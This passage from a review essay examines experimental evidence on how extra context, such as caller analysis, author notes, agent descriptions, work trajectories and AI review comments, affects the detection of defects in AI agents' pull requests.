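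The traditional analysis was not significantly better than the plain diff. With SemCIA, participants were significantly faster on three of the four tasks. They were not significantly faster at finding a wrong condition, which needed little navigation, and some said SemCIA made this task harder by hiding the code around the condition. The table shows results for the other three tasks on the longest file (2,389 lines). Each cell gives the share of bugs or calls that participants found and their average search time.

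| Task | Plain diff | Traditional analysis | SemCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a variable that hides another with the same name | 60%, 360 s | 0%, 420 s | 100%, 91 s |
| Find a call with wrong arguments | 50%, 284 s | 67%, 251 s | 100%, 45 s |
| Find all calls to changed functions | 29%, 349 s | 42%, 363 s | 100%, 169 s |

These differences look large, but each cell comes from only two to five reviews. In the two shorter files, participants found most of the bugs and calls even with the plain diff, so SemCIA mainly saved time there.

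The tasks were also easier than real review. Participants knew that each change contained a problem and which type to look for, so they could choose the view that showed it. A reviewer of an agent's pull request doesn't know whether it contains a problem or what type to look for, such as a wrong argument or a broken caller.

SemCIA analyses one file at a time, and each change in the experiment affected only one file, so the tool showed participants more of the file they were already reviewing. It would not have listed `orders.py` as a caller of `units_left`. The experiment supports showing people the relevant unchanged code in a long file, but it didn't test whether code from other files helps them.

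### The search for larger experiments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, list nine earlier controlled experiments on code review. The largest had 183, 106 and 85 participants, but these tested game-like review tools, the order of files and the display of existing comments. One experiment with 14 people told some of them which class had triggered the changes in the others. It measured how well they understood the change instead of how many defects they found. SemCIA's experiment is the only one on the list that combined added information about a change's effects with a count of bugs found. (The list credits it with 22 reviews, although the original paper reports 96.)

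Evaluations of other tools have been similarly limited. For *Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (2022), four people from industry and four from a university rated the usefulness, clarity and novelty of diffs that also showed values from running the code. The study did not measure whether they found more defects. Davila and Nunes describe Getty, a tool that runs a project's tests before and after a change and summarises differences in the program's behaviour. In the furniture example, such a summary could include the fact that `units_left` no longer returns `None`, if one of the tests looked up a product without a record.

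*CG-Diff* (2026) describes a newer tool that arranges a pull request by which functions call which. Developers reviewed one pull request with it and another on GitHub. The researchers studied how developers made sense of the changes, and told them the number of issues they found didn't matter. They also chose pull requests with few references to outside code, so the study couldn't test whether seeing such code helps.

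In di Biase and colleagues' experiment on splitting changes, the group that looked at related code more often didn't find more defects. This doesn't show that reading related code is useless, because nobody controlled how much of it each person read.

None of these experiments compared detection rates between people who saw only the diff and people who also saw the relevant code from other files. For agent pull requests, the case for repository context therefore rests on what reviewers say they need, the Microsoft data about familiarity, and the difficulty AI reviewers have with hidden bugs.

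### What the extra reading costs

Reading the code that calls a changed function can take much longer than reading the change itself. At 200 lines an hour, the diff of `units_left` takes about two minutes to read. If the shop's code calls the function in 12 places, each inside a 30-line function, reading all 12 functions adds 360 lines and almost two hours. A list of only each call and the three lines after it has 48 lines, which take about 14 minutes. In `orders.py`, those three lines include the check for `None`.

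Whether reading the list is worth 14 minutes depends on how often such changes break a caller. Suppose a missed defect creates ten hours of work for the shop. Reading the list then saves time overall if more than about one in 40 of these changes breaks a caller, assuming the reviewer always recognises the broken caller. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the threshold is about one in 20.

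Irrelevant entries raise the threshold because they take time to read and make the important ones harder to find. Hanam and colleagues found that basing the analysis on a line-by-line diff produced many false alarms. Moving a bracket to a new line could make a function look changed, and the analysis would then mark the code that used its result. Across the four types of effect, 23% to 49% of the marked places were false alarms of this kind. This may be why the traditional analysis didn't help participants.

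Extra material can also distract reviewers from the diff. In Spadini and colleagues' experiment, reading the tests first similarly seemed to distract reviewers from maintainability issues. The risk is probably greatest when an agent's pull request is already so large that most reviewers don't have time to read it all.

This is a reason to look up callers selectively. A change to a function's internal steps needs less checking elsewhere if its results stay the same. A change to what a function accepts, what it returns or when it fails can affect every caller. The diff of `units_left` contained a clear hint of such a change, because the agent had to edit the description of what the function returns. Searching the project for the function's name would then have led to `orders.py`. The risk in the change to `parse_price` was harder to spot, because the function's description stayed the same and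 the German importer depended on an error that the agent had good reason to remove.

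## What explanations, work logs and AI review comments add

Alongside the code, reviewers often see the author's notes, the prompt given to an agent, a log of the agent's work, or comments from an AI reviewer. They can learn things from this material that they wouldn't learn from the diff, but it can also lead them to check only what it mentions. In experiments with people, it has affected where they look more clearly than how many defects they find. AI reviewers find somewhat more problems when they can use the log of an agent's work.

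### Author's notes in the Cisco study

In about 15% of the reviews at Cisco, developers wrote comments for the reviewers before the review began, explaining what their code did and why. SmartBear called this author preparation. According to the full report, as Conley quotes it, reviews with at least one such comment never had more than 30 defects per thousand lines, and most often found none. Defect density in the other reviews varied widely.

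Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the sampled Cisco reviews, so finding none was common anyway. The lack of high defect densities is more striking, because about a third of reviews should have had more than 30 defects per thousand lines, based on SmartBear's description of the whole sample.

In CM Crossroads, SmartBear set out two opposite readings. Authors may have found and fixed their own mistakes while explaining the code, which left little for reviewers to find. Or the notes may have stopped reviewers from thinking. If the author writes that a line calls a certain function, the reviewer confirms that it does and never asks whether it should. With invented numbers for a 1,000-line change, both readings give the same density:

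| | Authors fixed mistakes first | Reviewers stopped thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Defects before the author writes notes | 40 | 40 |
| Defects the author fixes while writing them | 30 | 0 |
| Defects present at review | 10 | 40 |
| Defects the reviewer finds | 8 | 8 |
| Defects found per thousand lines | 8 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |

SmartBear looked for signs of either reading in a random sample of 300 reviews with author's notes. In many of them, reviewers argued with the notes or considered effects elsewhere in the code. SmartBear concluded that authors had fixed their mistakes before review, and it recommended writing such notes.

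This evidence shows that many reviewers kept thinking, but it doesn't show that authors had fixed anything. To show that, SmartBear would have needed to compare the code before and after the authors wrote their notes, or count the defects that surfaced later. Conley favoured the second reading, having felt less inclined to disagree when someone else was guiding the review, and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines with notes, a figure the report didn't include.

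Both readings could be partly true. Authors may also have written notes mainly for large changes, where high defect densities are rare. Careful authors may have been both more likely to write notes and less likely to make mistakes. Cisco didn't assign the notes at random, so the low defect density can't be attributed to the notes themselves.

The benefit SmartBear hoped for depends on authors rereading their code, which they can do without showing reviewers their notes. A team could ask a coding agent to check its own change before opening the pull request and show reviewers only the result. An agent that just writes a summary as its last step may never reread the code.

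### How agents describe their pull requests

Agents write a description for almost every pull request, whereas notes at Cisco were not routine. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions from five agents in 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, the dataset that ends in August 2025. The researchers used a program to measure features such as length, headings, lists and polite phrases, then looked at how people responded.

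| Agent | Style of description | Merged | Median time until closed or merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Plain text, the most polite | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists, standard title format | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13 hours |

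Watanabe and colleagues report that more structured descriptions were associated with faster responses and decisions. They stress that this is only an association, because the agents' tasks, projects and code complexity may also have differed.

The association also rests on very few cases. Only Codex used headings and lists often, so the result is mostly a comparison of Codex with four other agents. Half of the closed Codex pull requests were finished within about a minute, enough time to read four lines at 200 lines an hour. Reviewers can't have read these carefully on GitHub, so a good layout can't have helped much. Politeness had no obvious benefit either, since Cursor's pull requests drew the highest share of negative comments.

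The researchers measured the style of the descriptions but not their accuracy, and had no count of missed defects. Even an accurate description can steer reviewers away from a defect. In the online shop, the agent truthfully wrote that its change strips thousands separators before parsing and that all tests pass. A reviewer who checks only those two claims will find both correct and miss the pricing error. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give reviewers the same diff with different descriptions.

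### The AI label and the prompt

Labelling code as AI-written can influence how people read it, though experiments have found no effect on their verdicts. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, and the researchers had added faults to it.

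In two of the four files, a header attributed one or two segments to CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool, and quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same segments without the header, so code quality couldn't explain any difference between the two groups.

Participants looked longer at segments with the label. For a six-line segment with nested conditions, the label added about five seconds to the usual 15, or 33%. For a more complex segment of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made almost no difference for code that people could read quickly.

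Khojah and colleagues used the length of eye jumps to measure thoroughness, because people who read closely make shorter jumps than people who skim. The label had no effect on the length of these jumps, so they concluded that participants spent more time without reviewing more thoroughly. That conclusion may be too strict, because someone who reads a difficult condition twice, or pauses to think about it, can make jumps of the same length and still understand the code better. The researchers themselves cite a 2017 study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults.

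The defects that participants found were not scored, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. It also can't isolate the effect of the label, because the editor highlighted the labeled segments and the header contained a prompt to compare with the code. Either could hold a reader's attention without any distrust of AI.

In interviews, 20 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed what they looked for depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it expected the logic to be correct and checked style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. Labelling code as AI-written may therefore make some reviewers more likely to look for defects and others less likely.

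Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for. Five treated it as a requirement and repeatedly checked the code against it. Two did both. Comparing the prompt with the code also led some participants to question the request itself, for example by asking whether the author had intended the result.

Comparing code with the prompt can show that the agent misunderstood the request, but not that the request left something out. The shop's maintainer asked the agent to support prices like "1,299.00", and it did. The agent that changed `units_left` also followed its instructions when it replaced "None left" with "0 left". A reviewer who checked the code against either prompt would have found nothing wrong.

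Khojah and colleagues recommend making prompts available on demand instead of storing them as comments in the code. They add that when someone has worked with an AI over several turns, reviewers may need the whole conversation.

### A false assumption in an agent's trajectory

That conversation is only part of an agent's trajectory. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trajectories help AI reviewers find problems.

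One of their examples concerns cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data into typed objects. It can turn a dictionary containing the text "1" into an `Inner` object whose field `x` is the number 1. Developers can replace the normal conversion for a type with their own function, called a hook.

Someone asked a coding agent running GPT-5.5 to add partial conversion, which keeps the valid fields when others fail and reports the errors. In its eighth step, the agent wrote that it would build this as a path separate from the existing one, and that the new path could still use the registered hooks so developers' custom conversions would keep working.

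An AI reviewer that had the trajectory tested this claim. It registered a hook that ignores its input and always returns an `Inner` object containing 999, a number that could only come from the hook. Then it ran both kinds of conversion on the same data:

| Conversion of `{"x": "1"}` | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, `structure` | 999 | 999 |
| New method, `partial_structure` | 999 | 1 |

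The new method had skipped the hook. Its result, 1, looks reasonable because it is the normal conversion of "1", so a reviewer who didn't think about hooks would probably accept it. The reviewer knew from the agent's message which behaviour to check, and running the code confirmed the defect.

The same message could have misled a less suspicious reader who took it as fact. That reader would have had one less thing to worry about, which is the effect SmartBear feared author's notes might have. The message is useful as information only if the reviewer treats it as a claim to test.

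Failed tests in the trajectory can also help reviewers find bugs. In a task for FastAPI, a web framework, the agent had failed a test of which nested setting takes priority. It fixed the code, and all 11 tests in its chosen set passed. The final diff would show only the fixed code, but the AI reviewer could see the earlier failure. It guessed that the priority rules were still fragile and tried another nested case. It found that the code stored an unset option as "off", so an outer setting could no longer turn it on.

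### How much trajectories helped AI reviewers

Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each complete 113 programming tasks, producing 339 implementations with trajectories. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed all of them through two review tools. It could always inspect the diff and the repository, and the researchers varied what else it received.

The researchers scored the reviews against a list of problems in each implementation. To make the list, they had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the agent's code with a reference solution that the reviewers never saw and comment on the differences. This produced 882 reference comments. The recall in the table is the share of these comments that a review also raised, averaged over the six combinations of coding model and review tool.

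| Material besides the diff and repository | Recall, all comments | Recall, comments explaining a failed task | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.03% | 22.90% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Full trajectory | 25.87% | – | – |
| Trajectory, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.08% | 32.49% | $0.71–1.06 |
| Trajectory, from which the reviewer first picks useful parts | 27.83% | 31.65% | $0.60–0.91 |
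| Only the messages between user and agent | 29.03% | 30.81% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 40.40% | $1.13–2.06 |

For the evidence-linked map, an AI turned the trajectory into a short list of questions, typically eight. Each question came with the event that had prompted it, a place in the code and a way to check. The reviewer then worked through the questions and also made a separate pass through the code.

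The full trajectory helped least, perhaps because it is so long. The reviewers opened only about 10% of its text. The messages alone helped more at little extra cost, although they leave out every command and test result. Reviews with the map contained 1,994 comments in total and reviews without any trajectory material contained 1,945, so the gains don't come from commenting more.

Some of the gain may have come from the original request, which only the reviewers with trajectory material could read. The others received no description of the task, though reviewers normally have at least a pull request description. Knowing what the agent was supposed to build would help any reviewer. Nearly all the questions in the maps cited events beyond the request, so the trajectory did contribute ideas. But no group received only the diff and the request, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement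 the trajectory caused.

The reference comments are another weak point. Luo and colleagues tested their method on 100 human-written pull requests, where it recovered 81% of the human reviewers' comments. In that test, it compared each first version with the author's revision after review, so the differences largely matched what reviewers had asked for. In the main experiment, it compared two independent solutions, and a difference between them may just be another valid design. Only 51 of the 882 comments explained why an implementation had failed its task. The map's lead on those 51 is large, but it amounts to roughly nine comments.

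GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference comments, reviewed the code and judged whether the reviews matched the reference comments. Problems that this model tends to overlook may therefore be missing from both the reference comments and the reviews. The researchers also did not measure how many of the reviewers' unmatched comments were wrong.

The benefit was smaller for code from the newest of the three coding models. With the map, recall rose by 8 to 12 percentage points for code by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by only 2 to 3 points for code by GPT-5.6 Sol. The full trajectory reduced recall for GPT-5.6 Sol's code by one or two comments out of 185. The benefit may have been smaller because better agents leave fewer false assumptions in their messages, or because the reviewer was also GPT-5.6 Sol and already reasoned similarly.

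### What this suggests for people

The experiment gives a reason to test trajectories with human reviewers, but no estimate of how much they would help. Both examples depended on the reviewer writing and running a check within minutes. A human reviewer may have to set up the project first, and may be more willing to trust a confident explanation without checking it.

The length of a trajectory is a bigger problem for people than for AI reviewers. If an AI reviewer reads a tenth of a trajectory, a person will probably read less. A list of eight questions is more realistic, since someone could read it in a minute and decide which to pursue.

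Such a list might also narrow the search, because a reviewer who answered only its questions could miss problems that a plain reading would have revealed. For GPT-5.5's code in one of the two tools, reviews with the map recovered 58 reference comments that reviews without it had missed, but missed 28 that those reviews had recovered. This doesn't prove that the map narrowed the search, because two runs of the same method may also recover different comments. When Luo and colleagues repeated the reviews three times with the other tool, each method's recall changed little, but they don't report how many of the same comments it recovered each time.

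If the agent in the shop example never searched for other uses of `parse_price`, that omission would have been the reviewer's best clue. The reviewer could see it from the commands in the agent's trajectory, but the agent's messages might not mention it. The messages are the quickest part to read, and they are most useful when the agent has stated its assumption. "Every supplier writes prices with a decimal point" would have given the reviewer something to check.

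*Who Pays the Review Cost?* called in October 2026 for studies of which kinds of evidence, including validation logs and records of an agent's reasoning, improve the review of AI-written pull requests. Luo and colleagues' work provides an early answer, but only for AI reviewers.

### An experiment with AI review comments

Tufano and colleagues counted what people found when reviewing code with and without AI review comments. No experiment described here did the same for explanations or work logs. In the Tufano experiment, 29 professionals completed 72 reviews of Java and Python programs that had between 75 and 528 lines. They reviewed whole programs instead of diffs.

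The researchers had added 48 issues to the programs. In a third of the reviews, participants worked without help. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran GPT-4, a model several generations behind those of late 2026. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every added issue and nothing else. The researchers had written this review themselves but told participants that an AI had generated it.

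| Per review | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Participants kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Their final reviews were longer but did not include a larger share of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI reviews identified additional low-severity issues but no additional high-severity ones.

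ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If participants had kept those and then found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. They stayed at 50%, perhaps because they stopped looking for issues on their own, or because ChatGPT mostly found the issues that people would have found anyway.

Tufano and colleagues favour the first explanation because people who started from an AI review tended to comment on the lines it flagged. The unaided reviews together covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT's comments. Some of this difference is automatic, since reviewers who keep the same comments cover the same lines. But participants with ChatGPT's review also added only about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 in an unaided review, so the comments probably replaced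 some of their own searching.

The finding about serious issues is uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue were the same with and without ChatGPT's review, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 2. If people find 50% of the planted issues alone, they might find from 33% to 66% with the AI review. The experiment also provides little evidence about defects in particular, because only about 14 of the 48 planted issues were defects and the rest concerned maintainability.

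The AI reviews didn't save time either. The differences in the table aren't statistically significant, but even people with a complete and correct review had to read each comment and check it against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem in a randomized trial at Meta from October and November 2024, in which an AI wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these patches, because they felt responsible for checking them too. Collapsing the patches by default removed the delay. The trial gives no information about defects found.

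### What better AI reviewers might change

Claude Opus 5's detection rate of 71.9% on CRBugBench suggests that current AI reviewers are much stronger than GPT-4 was. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how people might use them. Participants given the complete review kept almost everything in it and so reported all the planted issues. If people generally accept what an AI reviewer reports and search less themselves, their detection rate will rise as the AI improves, but they will also tend to miss whatever it misses.

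That experiment did not test how people handle a strong AI reviewer that is sometimes wrong. Developers working on real projects seem less accepting of AI comments than the participants were. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit. Some of those comments were false alarms, and others were redundant, out of scope or at odds with the project's practices. The experiment's participants had less reason to object on such grounds because they were reviewing small, unfamiliar programs.

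The experiment with GPT-4 is the newest one described here that counts the defects people find with and without AI comments. Yang and colleagues still relied on it in October 2026 when they warned against trusting AI reviews too much. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the improvements that the human reviewers had suggested, but about 40% of its additional comments were meaningful. People and AI reviewers can therefore complement each other, provided that people still look for problems themselves.

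Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after people have written their own comments, though they didn't test this. The best support comes from *First Impressions*, a 2026 experiment on product reviews. AI summaries swayed people's opinions more when they appeared before other customers' reviews than after them, while the customers' reviews had the same influence in either position. These results may not apply to code review, which is less a matter of opinion because a reviewer can check a comment by reading or running the code.

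Developers may not want to wait for an AI review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that the first tool made reviews more accurate. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers that looked at the code before the trajectory recovered less than those that started from the agent's messages, so reading the code first isn't always better, at least for AI.

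In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 46% of developers were often worried that relying too much on AI makes reviews shallower. They offered helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI reviews, such as imprecise comments, but none for this one. Hiding the AI's comments until the reviewer has reached a first verdict would be easy to try, and a team could measure the effect by adding a few known defects to the changes under review.
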